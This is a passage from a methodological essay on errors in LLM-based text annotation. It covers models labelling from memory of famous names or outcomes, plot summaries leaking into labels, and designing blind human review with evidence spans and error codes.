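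Returns, however, measure labelling only indirectly. On the web headlines, the masked version was wrong about the next price movement 39 per cent of the time and the original 18 per cent, but where only one version made a directional call, the original's mistakes cost more. A more direct measure is how often hiding the name changed the label's direction, which happened for about 13 per cent of the Thomson Reuters headlines in the training period.

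In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) found changes of a similar size. Their seven models rated passages from Japanese earnings reports from 1 to 5, with and without the company's name in the prompt. For the six models they accessed online, 12 to 33 per cent of ratings differed between the two prompts, usually by one point. GPT-3.5's ratings changed most. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different ratings to an identical prompt. On the other hand, the paper's sample passage mentions "the Nissan Group", so leaving the name out of the prompt may not always have hidden the company.

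#### Measuring recall directly

Neither study shows whether the model remembered a particular outcome. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this by giving Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and allowed the answer "unknown". Their measure of recall adds the probabilities that the model assigned to the two definite answers:

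recall = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model gives a definite answer, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a $765 million government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The shares had risen roughly 318 per cent. Average recall fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

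The next step was to see whether recall affects the labels that the model gives to headlines. In simplified form, the test is:

next-day return = b₁ × label + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (label × recall) + error

If b₃ is positive, the labels predict returns better where the model recalls more. It was positive for the period up to 2023. The sample contained 91,357 headlines about 1,587 firms, according to slides for the study under an earlier title, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the label's effect by about 32 per cent. In the same test on earnings calls, with companies' later investment as the outcome, the increase was about 12 per cent. For headlines from 2024, this effect of recall disappeared.

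This is good evidence that the model remembers outcomes, and somewhat weaker evidence that it uses them in labelling. The days the model recalls well may also have unusually dramatic news, so that any reader could guess the price movement from the headline. The 2024 data can't rule this out, because recall was close to zero for almost every headline.

#### What masking removes besides memory

Comparing masked and unmasked text can also overstate how much a model relies on memory. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini use earnings calls to estimate how likely a company's credit rating was to fall. The calls took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have learned the outcomes, but the original transcripts still gave better predictions than the anonymised ones.

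One reason is that the masking removed not only names but also figures and dates, which are proper evidence from the text. But company names also helped. Wu and colleagues point out that 10,000 layoffs may signal collapse at a failing retailer but discipline at a profitable technology firm. They count the loss of that context as a drawback, which is reasonable in forecasting. For an annotator restricted to the text, the loss would be a benefit, unless the transcript itself showed which kind of firm it was.

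The effect on most financial labels may be modest. According to the abstract of William Mullins's talk at the Universidad de Chile, sentiment labels from original and disguised texts agreed over 90 per cent of the time in a study of more than 500,000 news articles. That figure covers only articles in which models could no longer identify the company.

### Which texts carry the most risk

A corpus is more at risk the more of these features it has.

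| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| People and organisations | Little known, and with uncommon names | In the news for years, or sharing a name with someone who has been |
| Evidence in the passage | States the answer plainly | Lacks the answer or is ambiguous, as in headlines, short posts and brief extracts |
| Type of label | A stated fact | A stance, sentiment or rating |
| Topic | No well-known positions | The speaker or source has a known position on it |
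| Date | After the model's training data ends | Earlier, with a widely reported outcome |

Labelling from memory is a particular problem when the evidence is weak and the names are famous. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) found this pattern when Claude had to pick the 20 best drug targets for a cancer using only the data in a table of genes. Hiding the gene names changed 10 per cent of the choices for a leukaemia with clear data and 25 per cent for a brain cancer with weaker data. The task wasn't text annotation and covered only four cancers, but the result fits the one for political statements, where the party's name had the most influence when the wording was neutral.

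In the extreme case, a model can act on a name alone. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a trading model that received no market data still bought and sold shares when it could see the companies' ticker symbols, but held cash when the researchers replaced the symbols with codes.

Researchers can estimate the damage by counting the passages that contain a recognisable name but lack evidence for the label. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 articles, of which 30,000 are about well-known people, and 12,000 of those don't indicate the person's occupation. At GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of 17 per cent, the model would add about 2,040 unsupported occupations. That is only 2 per cent of the corpus, so a random check of 200 articles would include about four. But if the other 18,000 articles about well-known people do state an occupation, the count of stated occupations for this group would be 11 per cent too high.

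If most of these people have been famous for years, 30.7 per cent is a better guess, and the number rises to nearly 3,700. For a model that abstains as reliably as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, even the cautious upper limit of 0.3 per cent gives only about 36. The choice of model can therefore matter more than any property of the corpus, at least for factual fields like this one.

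## How summaries and other context in the prompt reach the label

Even a model that never labels from memory can take information from supplied context, such as a plot summary.

No published study seems to have measured how often labels change when a researcher adds a summary to an otherwise identical prompt. The available evidence comes from projects that supplied context for other reasons, and from experiments on how irrelevant words in a prompt affect a model's output.

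### A quiet scene and a later murder

Suppose a researcher wants to know how conflict builds up over a novel. A model rates each passage from 1 to 5 on the conflict scale that Johnson and colleagues wrote. A 1 means that the passage contains no conflict, not even implied conflict. A 3 means that conflict is noticeable but not dominant, and a 5 means that the passage is fundamentally about it. This invented passage comes from chapter three:

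> Edith poured the tea while Harold read out the cricket scores. Somebody was mowing the lawn next door. "You'll want sugar," she said, and passed him the bowl.

The passage alone is a 1. But the researcher adds a summary to every prompt so that the model will know who the characters are: "Edith is married to Harold. She learns that he has gambled away their house, and in chapter nine she poisons his tea." The model might now rate the passage 3 and explain that the domestic routine hides tension and that the sugar is ominous. A reader who has finished the novel might well agree, but one who has only reached chapter three would see two people having tea.

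This can change the result of the study. Suppose passages before the murder have an average conflict score of 1.2 without the summary and 2.0 with it, while later passages average 4.5 either way. The summary then reduces the measured rise in conflict from 3.3 points to 2.5 and makes the novel appear tense from the start.

The first sentence of the summary might help with some passages. The second causes the trouble, and the model doesn't need it to understand the tea scene.

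### When a passage needs context

Annotators add context because many short passages make little sense alone. "He put it back before she noticed" could describe a theft or a surprise party.

*Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of how to summarise conversations as they unfold, has a useful test for whether an important remark can be summarised clearly from the current stretch of dialogue alone. Three language models judged each remark, and the majority decided. The models checked for pronouns that nothing nearby explained, vague nouns, missing attributes and unstated reasoning. They did not count missing information that would merely enrich the summary.

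That last rule would help annotators too. A coder can rate the conflict in the tea scene without knowing about Edith and Harold's marriage, even though it enriches the scene. But in "He put it back before she noticed," the coder needs to know what "it" is. The answer can still affect the label, since putting back a stolen necklace suggests more conflict than putting back a birthday present. The codebook therefore has to specify whether an object's identity counts as evidence when it comes from another page.

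Some tasks need much more context, such as predicting how an online community will react to a story. Mire and colleagues' models sometimes failed to use the context even when the prompt included summaries of the community and the conversation. The researchers examined the 100 predictions that human raters had found least plausible, and a recurring problem was that predictions fit the story on its own but not the conversation around it. One example was the peaceful reading of the older parent's errand in a thread about dementia and driving. The paper doesn't give the number of such cases.

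The same study measured how much context mattered. Mire and colleagues trained several versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate GPT-4o's predictions, giving each version a different amount of context. They then scored how similar in meaning each version's predictions were to GPT-4o's, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Context given to the small model | Average similarity to GPT-4o's predictions |
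|---|---|
| None | 0.517 |
| Community only | 0.521 |
| Conversation only | 0.539 |
| Community and conversation | 0.542 |

Conversation context made a small but statistically significant difference of 0.16 standard deviations. Adding community context to it made no reliable difference (p = 0.064).

These figures don't measure summary bleeding. GPT-4o had the full context when it wrote the reference predictions, so a model given the same context should match them more closely, whether the context contributed proper background or stray details. The 278 people surveyed judged at least 94 per cent of GPT-4o's predictions plausible, but they had also read the context. Including the context was reasonable for predicting readers' reactions, but testing a task restricted to the target text would have required reference answers written from the story alone.

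### What a summary adds

A summary reflects the summariser's choices about what matters, and sometimes contains mistakes. In Mire and colleagues' project, GPT-4o summarised the opening post, up to five comments above the story in the thread, and up to five earlier replies at the same level. It then summarised those summaries and condensed the results again. The researchers acknowledge that information can be lost at each step.

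Two raters checked at least 30 summaries of each type against the sources, scoring factual consistency and relevance from 1 to 5. Every average was at least 4. Relevance was hardest to judge for conversation histories, where the raters gave the same score only 30 per cent of the time, although they were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. Other projects should copy this check, but it can't detect summary bleeding, which can happen even when the summary is accurate, as the summary of Edith's crime was.

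A summary can also omit the one detail needed to interpret a passage. In a thread about a fight between Conor McGregor and Chad Mendes, the last speaker said McGregor should have won the round. GPT-4o's summary mentioned only that users were debating who won. If the next comment were "Exactly", a model given that summary could not tell which fighter the commenter favoured.

Summaries of whole books can contain more errors. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 14 people checked summaries of 26 recent books they had already read. Five models wrote the summaries, which contained 3,158 separate claims. The readers judged 91 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, against 69 per cent for Mixtral, an open model. That is about two doubtful claims per summary for Claude and nearly nine for Mixtral. These models date from early 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

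The types of error found in summaries are a particular problem for annotation. Of the false claims that Kim, Chang and colleagues analysed, 39 per cent concerned the state of a character or relationship and 32 per cent concerned an event. One summary said that a character "stirs up tensions" with a palace server, but the reader who checked it found no basis for this in the book. Including that summary in the prompt could raise a conflict score because of tension that isn't in the novel.

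Even the strongest models in the study gave too much weight to the ends of books, but an annotator of early chapters needs to keep late events out of the prompt.

Material from outside the story can also get into a summary. Kim, Chang and colleagues left the front and back matter in the book files, so the models could draw on acknowledgements, publishers' notes or lists of other titles. One summary wrongly called *Wildfire* the first book in its series. The reader who corrected this noted that the book itself doesn't give its place in the series. The model could have taken the claim from the publisher's pages or its training, or made it up. Removing those pages before summarising would rule out the first possibility.

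### Summaries that say very little

One way to reduce the risk is to keep the summary shallow. Johnson and colleagues gave their human annotators a short description of the document that each three-sentence passage came from, meant to indicate the genre and topic without biasing the ratings. Llama 3.1 8B wrote each description from three extracts from the start, middle and end of the document. The researchers instructed it to write "extremely surface-level summaries" with no speculation or interpretation, and capped the length at 300 characters.

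For the tea scene, such a description might be "a novel about a married couple in an English village", which gives a coder some context without mentioning the poison.

Whether a shallow summary is harmless depends on the label. Two of Johnson and colleagues' scales measure how strongly a passage places the reader in a specific time and place. A passage that names a year or era can score 4 out of 5 for time. If the summary says "a history of Glasgow trams in the 1930s", a coder may carry the city and decade over to a passage that mentions neither. The same summary would hardly affect a conflict rating.

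The models' prompts probably did not include these descriptions. The published instructions are to read and rate a passage, with no mention of a summary, but the paper doesn't include the message that contained the passage. If the models received only the passage, this kind of bleeding could not have affected their labels, but it might have affected the human labels they were compared with.

The results show no sign of a serious mismatch. On the time and place scales, where a mismatch would be most likely to appear, the three models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.71 for time and 0.75 for place between pairs of humans. But Johnson and colleagues did not have anyone rate the passages without the descriptions, so the descriptions' effect on the human ratings is unknown.

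### Earlier text without later text

Instead of a summary, a researcher can give the model only the story up to the target passage. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for a benchmark called OAKS. Part of OAKS is a set of 870 multiple-choice questions about 39 novels. The researchers split each novel into chunks of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked the same questions after every chunk.

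The right answer changes as the story proceeds. For example, a question about *Pride and Prejudice* might ask for Elizabeth's opinion of Mr Darcy. At first the correct choice is that the question cannot be answered yet. Then she finds him proud and disagreeable, and much later she respects him. A model that answers "respects him" in the opening chapters is wrong at that point, even though she does come to respect him later in the novel.

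Because the prompt contains no later text, any knowledge of later events must come from the model's memory. Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to limit the use of memory by removing titles and authors' names, and by telling models not to use prior knowledge of a story "even if you recognize it". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still chose the wrong answer 23 per cent of the time.

The paper doesn't sort these errors by cause, so it isn't clear how many came from later events. The most suggestive measure is what Kim, Lee and colleagues call prescience, which counts how often the model was already giving the new answer before the correct answer changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on did this at 13.9 per cent of the changes.

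That looks like knowledge of the plot, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The same model had a prescience rate of 14.1 per cent on the other part of OAKS, which tracks made-up facts, such as who is in which room, that it could hardly have memorised. A model that is slow to change its answer can also appear prescient. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, Elizabeth's opinion returns to "proud and disagreeable" after two other answers. A model that had never changed its answer would be wrong in between, then count as prescient when the opinion changed back.

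A separate analysis compared the models' answers with the evidence they used. In 14.2 per cent of cases, or 43 per cent of the right answers in that sample, the answer was right but the evidence was wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute most of these cases to the model's own knowledge or to its use of the wrong passage, but don't say how many had each cause. The sample also seems unusually difficult, since only a third of the answers were right, compared with an average of 57.5 per cent for all models on the novels. Memory of famous novels probably explains some of the errors in OAKS, but the paper gives no basis for estimating how many.

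A model may not need all of the earlier text. On the benchmark's novels, Qwen3 30B scored 62.8 per cent with as much of the preceding story as it could take, 62.6 per cent with only the latest 30 chunks, and 64.6 per cent with the latest 15 plus 15 that a search tool had picked as relevant. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may mean little. Even 30 chunks is far more context than most annotators would add to a short passage.

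Leaving later text out of the prompt prevents spoilers but not summary bleeding. If Edith and Harold had quarrelled in chapter two, a model with that chapter in its prompt might still find tension in the tea scene.

### Can irrelevant context affect the answer?

A model given a summary may be influenced by its irrelevant parts as well as its helpful ones. In a study of semantic leakage, *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant information in prompts affected the output of all 13 models they studied. They also found the effect in languages other than English.

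In their example, the man who likes yellow is also the man whose job the model has to guess, so the model could be treating his taste as a weak clue. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested this by giving the irrelevant detail to someone else. One version of a prompt read "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is", and another asked about Michael's favourite food instead. The study used 246 such prompts in each of three versions and compared them with prompts that left out the first sentence. The mention of koalas still influenced the answer when the question was about Michael.

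This matters for neighbouring passages and worked examples, which are usually about other people. A worked example about a bitter divorce could make a model more likely to find conflict in the next couple it reads about. When Mire and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort predictions into categories, they included 10 to 30 worked examples in each prompt and chose most of them partly for their similarity to the item. Similar examples help show how to apply a rule, but they may also make details more likely to carry over. The study did not test for this.

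A more capable model might not solve the problem. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Smilga which found that larger models leak more. The paper extends the idea to information that a model is told to hide. One model writes a creative text on an unrelated subject, and a second model tries to detect the secret's influence on it. An instruction to ignore a plot summary is similar, since the model has to keep information in its prompt from affecting what it writes.

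None of these experiments involved annotation. When a model completes "Michael's favorite food is", nothing in the prompt determines the answer, so even a weak association can change it. An annotation prompt contains a passage, labels and rules for choosing between them, so leakage should be weaker when the passage clearly supports one label. It is more likely to matter for vague passages and for ratings, just as party names had the most effect on neutrally worded political statements.

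### Choosing how much context to give

There are four main options. No study seems to have compared them on the same passages, so the gains and losses below are mostly inferred from the evidence above.

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| **No context.** The model sees only the target text. | Nothing can reach the label from a summary or neighbouring passage. | The model cannot resolve some references, and may misread irony or replies. More labels will be "cannot determine". |
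| **Superficial context.** The prompt adds the genre, the topic or the identity of "he". | The model gets some orientation without the plot. | A date, place or genre can decide some labels by itself. |
| **Marked-off context.** The prompt adds full background in a separate block, with an instruction to use it only for understanding the passage. | The model can resolve most references. | The model still has the whole plot and may use it despite the instruction. |
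| **Two passes.** The model labels the passage alone, then again with context, and the researcher keeps both labels. | The researcher can see which labels change. | It costs about twice as much, and the researcher needs a rule for choosing between the labels. |

Marking off the context is convenient, but it is the hardest option to trust. In the closest available test, telling models to ignore party names did not remove the names' effect. Separate blocks also don't guarantee that a model will use the context when it should. Mire and colleagues' prompts had separate fields for the story, the community and the conversation, but some predictions still didn't reflect the conversation.

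If a codebook restricts evidence to the target text, it is safer to label in two passes, first without the summary and then with it. The first pass has to take place in a separate conversation so that the model has not already seen the summary. The researcher keeps the first label unless it is "cannot determine", in which case the second label can replace it, with a note that it depends on context. The tea scene would keep its label of 1. "He put it back before she noticed" would get a label only in the second pass.

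This rule fails when a passage seems clear but the context reverses its meaning. The sarcastic praise for the train to Leeds would keep its first-pass "positive" label, and the errand in the dementia thread would still be labeled peaceful. If the research question is how people who know the background would read a text, the model should have that background from the start, but nothing from beyond the point those readers had reached.

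In a variation on the second pass, the model fills the gaps in the passage before labelling it, for example by replacing "it" with "the necklace". The edited passage then goes into a fresh prompt without the summary. Kim, Chang and colleagues used a similar step when they had GPT-4 split summaries into claims that made sense on their own. They checked 100 of the claims and found no added or incorrect information. A model that edits a passage with a whole plot summary in its prompt has more opportunity to add something, such as "the poisoned sugar". But a reviewer can see and delete an added word more easily than they can tell whether a summary influenced a score of 3.

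## Finding the errors in human review

To find summary bleeding, a reviewer has to judge whether the passage supports each label, not whether the label is true. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) describes a package for labelling the actions and traits of fictional characters. Its review screen shows the model's label beside the text, but the default options, "correct", "questionable" and "incorrect", don't distinguish between these two judgements. In a demonstration on the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, a reviewer rated 95 of 100 labels correct. Someone who has watched the series for years could easily accept a label for Homer that the scene doesn't support, and it would be counted as correct. Researchers can change the options, so they could add "true but not in the text".

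### The steps in order

1. Draw one random sample from the texts most at risk, such as short texts about famous people, and another from the rest. Record the size of each group.
2. Give the reviewer the passage and the codebook, but not the model's label, its explanation or any context that the codebook excludes. The reviewer labels the passage.
3. The reviewer copies out an evidence span for every label. For "cannot determine", the reviewer writes "none" and notes what is missing.
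4. Reveal the model's label and the rest of its prompt. The reviewer decides whether the passage supports the model's label and, if it doesn't, assigns an error code: memory, supplied context, over-reading or other.
5. A second reviewer repeats steps 2 to 4 on a share of the items without seeing the first reviewer's answers.
6. The two reviewers settle their disagreements by pointing to words in the passage. They keep a copy of their original answers.

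Step 4 applies even when the reviewer and the model chose the same label, because both may have relied on outside knowledge. The evidence span guards against this, since a reviewer who writes "entertainment" for Sheryl Crow will find no supporting words to copy.

To choose an error code, the reviewer first looks for words in the passage that might support the model's label. If the passage has such words but they are too weak, the code is "over-reading". If it has none, the reviewer searches the rest of the prompt, and if the supporting information is there, the code is "supplied context". Information that is nowhere in the prompt but is true of the person or book suggests "memory". "Other" covers misread sentences, wrong categories and invented facts.

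The code is an informed guess about the cause. If the information could have come from the prompt or the model's memory, the reviewer can record "supplied context, possibly memory" and leave the question for a later test.

### A filled-in review sheet

The first item comes from Wang and Song's audit. The other two are made up.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." | Edith pours the tea, Harold reads out the cricket scores, and she passes him the sugar. | "Tom left the clinic at six, still in his scrubs." |
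| Question | Occupation | Conflict, from 1 to 5 | Occupation |
| Reviewer's label | Cannot determine | 1 | Cannot determine |
| Reviewer's evidence span | None; no mention of work | None; no dispute or threat | "clinic", "scrubs"; could be a nurse, doctor or technician |
| Did the reviewer recognise anyone? | Yes | No | No |
| *Revealed afterwards:* model's label | Entertainment | 3 | Doctor |
| Passage's best support for it | None | "You'll want sugar"; ordinary politeness | "scrubs"; too weak |
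| In the supplied context? | No context supplied | Yes; the summary says she poisons his tea | No context supplied |
| Error code | Memory | Supplied context | Over-reading |
| Second reviewer | Agrees | Agrees on the error; gave a 2 | First chose "doctor"; changed after discussion |

The row about recognition is useful later for checking the reviewers. If they accept more labels about people they recognise than about people they don't, they may be relying on outside knowledge themselves.

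In item 2, the model's label has a possible evidence span, but only a reader who knows about the poison would find the span ominous, so the code is "supplied context" rather than "over-reading".

### Why reviewers miss the error

A reviewer who knows that Sheryl Crow is a singer has no reason to question the word "entertainment". People also find it hard to set aside what they know, as the coders of the Austrian party statements did.

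In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of a model's explanation. The researchers looked at cases where the explanation was right but the person judged wrongly, and in 46.4 per cent of them the person had relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One false claim described a music room at Alcatraz where inmates could play as a reward. A participant who had toured the prison believed they remembered it.

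Some participants also saw retrieved articles. Most of their mistakes came from misreading the evidence (38.1 per cent) or guessing when they had too little of it (28.6 per cent). One person found "just a couple" of Bee Gees tours in the articles and still accepted the claim that there had been eleven. These participants had to decide whether a claim was true, so they were allowed to use their own knowledge. Reviewers of annotations have a stricter task, but they may have the same habits.

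#### What a visible suggestion does

Showing reviewers the model's label also causes anchoring, where people stay close to the first plausible answer they see. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines, using 20 labels such as "family and friends" and "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote. One group worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions in a list or already highlighted on the form.

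| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's labels | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, scored against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average seconds per quote | 54 | 66–79 |

The F1 of 0.79 and the count of 19 come from the group that saw a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so it appeared to improve only because the human labels changed. Someone studying why people got vaccinated would also reach a different conclusion, since "basing decisions on data" went from the least common personal motive to one of the more common ones.

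The suggestions didn't save time. The aided groups took longer, possibly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but on test questions with clear answers they did no better or worse than the unaided group. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often they followed them.

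This experiment doesn't show that the unaided labels were right. The themes were open to interpretation and unaided workers often disagreed, so some suggestions may have pointed out things the workers had missed. Reviewers may also resist suggestions better when they are experts, or when the question is whether a sentence states someone's job. But labels that move this far towards the model's cannot serve as an independent check on the model.

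Anchoring can also happen when the task is to compare a summary strictly with its source. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had found in story summaries. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character named Hope the victim of a curse. Reviewers agreed that this was an error because the story says the curse was on her father. But Hope also says the curse condemned her to her way of life, so the summary was right.

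#### Hiding the right thing

Reviewers in a blind review can still see the judgment they are checking. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to criticise machine-written stories, and the researchers checked a sample of the criticisms. They did not know which system had written each story or which model had criticised it, but they read each criticism before deciding whether the story justified it. They agreed with 136 of 160 criticisms from one model and 132 of 160 from the other. Those figures measure how often a criticism seemed reasonable once it had been made, not how often an independent reader would have made it.

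When reviewers can see a model's labels, agreement partly measures how willing they are to leave a label alone. The temptation to show the labels is still strong. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, with agreement of 70 to 80 per cent. The study then tried blind annotation, but went back to visible labels for another 160 texts.

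*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a sentence reveals about its speaker, follows the order recommended here, with annotators making their first judgement before they see the model's output. Checking that output afterwards is valuable because people miss things too. In the project's original large-scale annotation, the labels people gave were usually right, but they often missed labels in most categories, with recall around 0.5. For example, they missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but the model found it. A disagreement between the reviewer and the model is therefore a reason to reread the passage, not proof that the model was wrong.

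Removing the model's label from the reviewer's file is safer than asking the reviewer not to look at it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study comparing two versions of an experiment on a language model, the outside annotator received a form that omitted the version name and the result of an automatic filter. The same approach works with spreadsheets if the reviewer enters blind labels in one file and receives a second file with the model's labels only after returning the first. The model's explanation also belongs in the second file, because a fluent explanation can be as persuasive as the label.

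### When reviewers find errors that aren't there

Strict instructions can produce the opposite problem. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short promotional "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. In the study, 124 paid crowd workers read 496 highlights alongside the descriptions and marked any words they judged incorrect, misleading or "non-checkable", meaning that the description did not contain the information. They marked non-checkable content in 20 per cent of the highlights, misleading content in 19 per cent and incorrect content in 7 per cent.

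Experts from the company then examined 60 of the marked spans, 20 of each type, and found no error in 32, slightly over half. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the rate of non-checkable content. Halving it would not necessarily give the true rate, because the 60 spans included equal numbers of each type and the experts did not look for errors that the workers had missed.

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as missing when they couldn't find it quickly. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, even though the instructions encouraged workers to use their browser's search function. Only 24 per cent of workers passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight that described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The researchers had run three pilot studies, offered a bonus for passing the checks and spent almost £800.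 They concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgement may be subjective.

The workers also disagreed about where the errors were. The spans marked by two groups matched with an F1 of about 0.3 if any overlap counted as a match, and between 0.1 and 0.2 if the type of error also had to match.

The codebook's rule for doubtful cases affects the number of false alarms. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells judges to mark a summary sentence faithful only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every claim in it, and to mark it unfaithful if they are in doubt. Under that rule, sentences that judges are unsure about count as errors. For an audit of annotations, it is better to record "unsure" separately and send the item to the second reviewer.

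#### Proving that something is missing

When the source doesn't support a label, a reviewer has no supporting words to quote. In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) suggest marking the part of the source that is most relevant to the unsupported statement. Sometimes that part contradicts the statement or nearly matches it, for example because it attributes a climate plan to the prime minister instead of the mayor. Sometimes it is only the place where the information would have appeared, such as the one sentence about the mayor, and some statements have no such place. Two experts reviewed a sample of unfaithful summary sentences and judged that 36 per cent had only an expected place in the source and 17 per cent had no such place.

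For the hotel descriptions, a worker who claimed that a swimming pool was missing would have had to mark the sentence about the hotel's facilities. This requirement makes the worker read the sentence and lets a second person check the claim in seconds.

Highlighting the relevant source sentences also speeds up review of long documents. Ernst and colleagues had four research students judge 76 sentences from summaries of interviews and meetings, with transcripts that averaged about 950 words. Highlighting cut the students' time per sentence by 30 per cent, from 108 seconds to 76. Their accuracy was 82 per cent with highlights and 78 per cent without, a small difference for a test of this size.

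Trained annotators had chosen those highlights. When Google's Gemini chose them instead, in a smaller test with two annotators and 14 documents, the time per sentence fell from 118 to 86 seconds, but accuracy also fell from 77 to 68 per cent. The annotators found Gemini's highlights less focused, and some spanned several paragraphs. Highlights from a model are another kind of suggestion, so they belong after the blind label. They also offer little benefit for a passage of two or three sentences.

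Some labels will never have a neat evidence span. Kim, Chang and colleagues found that a claim such as "X is the protagonist" could require knowledge of the entire book, and citing the entire book is useless to a reviewer. A rating for the overall tone of a chapter has the same problem. The reviewer can quote two or three typical sentences, but a second opinion will be more informative.

### A finer set of codes for over-reading

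The code "over-reading" may be too coarse if most of the errors fall under it. Liu and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme, FP-TAX, in their study of biological labels. It divides unsupported labels into five categories and relies on the labels forming a hierarchy from general to specific. The counts below cover all 86 real errors they found.

| FP-TAX category | What went wrong | Example | Errors | Code in the review sheet |
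|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity mismatch | Right topic, but too general or too specific | The passage supports the organisation of one part of a light-sensing cell; the label is the development of the whole cell | 11 | Other |
| Semantic scope shift | A different kind of process | Learning labelled as memory | 5 | Other |
| Context over-generalisation | One observation treated as a whole process | Details of one cell type labelled as organ development | 31 | Over-reading |
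| Lexical triggering | A keyword prompted a label that often goes with it | "Testis" labelled as development of the male gonad | 11 | Over-reading |
| Inferential overreach | An added cause or mechanism | Degeneration labelled as programmed cell death | 28 | Over-reading |

A reviewer applies the categories in order. If the label is on the same branch of the hierarchy as a supported label, the error is a granularity mismatch. If it is on an unrelated branch, the error is a scope shift. Otherwise, the reviewer chooses among the last three categories based on what the model used in place of the missing evidence.

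Over-generalisation and overreach together make up 69 per cent of the 86 errors. The paper's figure of 56.7 per cent is their share of all 104 labels first counted as wrong, including the 18 that the passages turned out to support.

Those 18 labels show why a reviewer should go back to the passage before deciding that the model is wrong. One label described the organisation of the outer segment of a light-sensing cell, which the passage discusses at length. The original human annotators could not have chosen it in 2010 because the official list of processes did not include it until 2011. The human labels also contained mistakes. Somebody had labelled a passage about mouse skin with "visual perception", apparently because the passage contained the phrase "visual boundary".

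FP-TAX has no category for errors that come from the model's memory of a particular person or book. The label "Entertainment" for Sheryl Crow would probably be coded as lexical triggering, with her name as the keyword. That would hide the difference between a loose association, which better definitions might prevent, and a remembered fact. It is therefore best to assign one of the four main codes first and use FP-TAX only to subdivide over-reading.

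### What a second reviewer adds

Different review methods reveal different errors, as Subbiah and colleagues showed with 96 summaries of 32 amateur stories from Reddit. They combined the results of three methods and found errors in 60 of the summaries.

| Method | Faulty summaries found, out of 60 | Sound summaries wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three hired annotators judged each sentence | 35 | See below |
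| Three of the researchers judged whole summaries, then discussed them | 43 | See below |
| Three other hired reviewers judged whole summaries with GPT-4's list of possible errors | 50 | 15 |

The researchers accepted every error that the first two methods found, so the study doesn't show how many were false alarms. They checked the third method's results by hand. Only the reviewers with GPT-4's list noticed that one summary described a rescue team as "about to leave", which nothing in the story supported. Unsupported details like this are easy to miss because they don't contradict anything.

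GPT-4's list helped reviewers find more errors, but it also led them to accept errors that weren't real. A sensible compromise is to have reviewers label first without seeing any automated flags, then recheck whatever was flagged.

The sentence-by-sentence annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.85), yet they missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. The researchers initially agreed on only 46 per cent of summaries but found more of the faulty ones after discussion. High agreement can mean that all the annotators are careful or that they all miss the same errors, including unsupported labels that they know to be true.

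If possible, the second reviewer should therefore have different background knowledge from the first. For a study of American celebrities, that could be someone who doesn't follow American entertainment. Alternatively, the second reviewer could work from a copy with the names masked.

#### Choosing reviewers

The choice of reviewers can matter more than the method. Subbiah and colleagues gave the same task to two groups of online workers. Those from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 97 per cent of the summaries faithful, while those from Upwork judged 64 per cent faithful.

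Test items help identify careless reviewers. To catch this error, some of them should be passages like the one about Crow's garden, where the name suggests an answer that the text doesn't support. Wang and Song recommend including such passages whenever researchers validate a model's labels. A reviewer who keeps writing "entertainment" needs more training or should be moved to other work.

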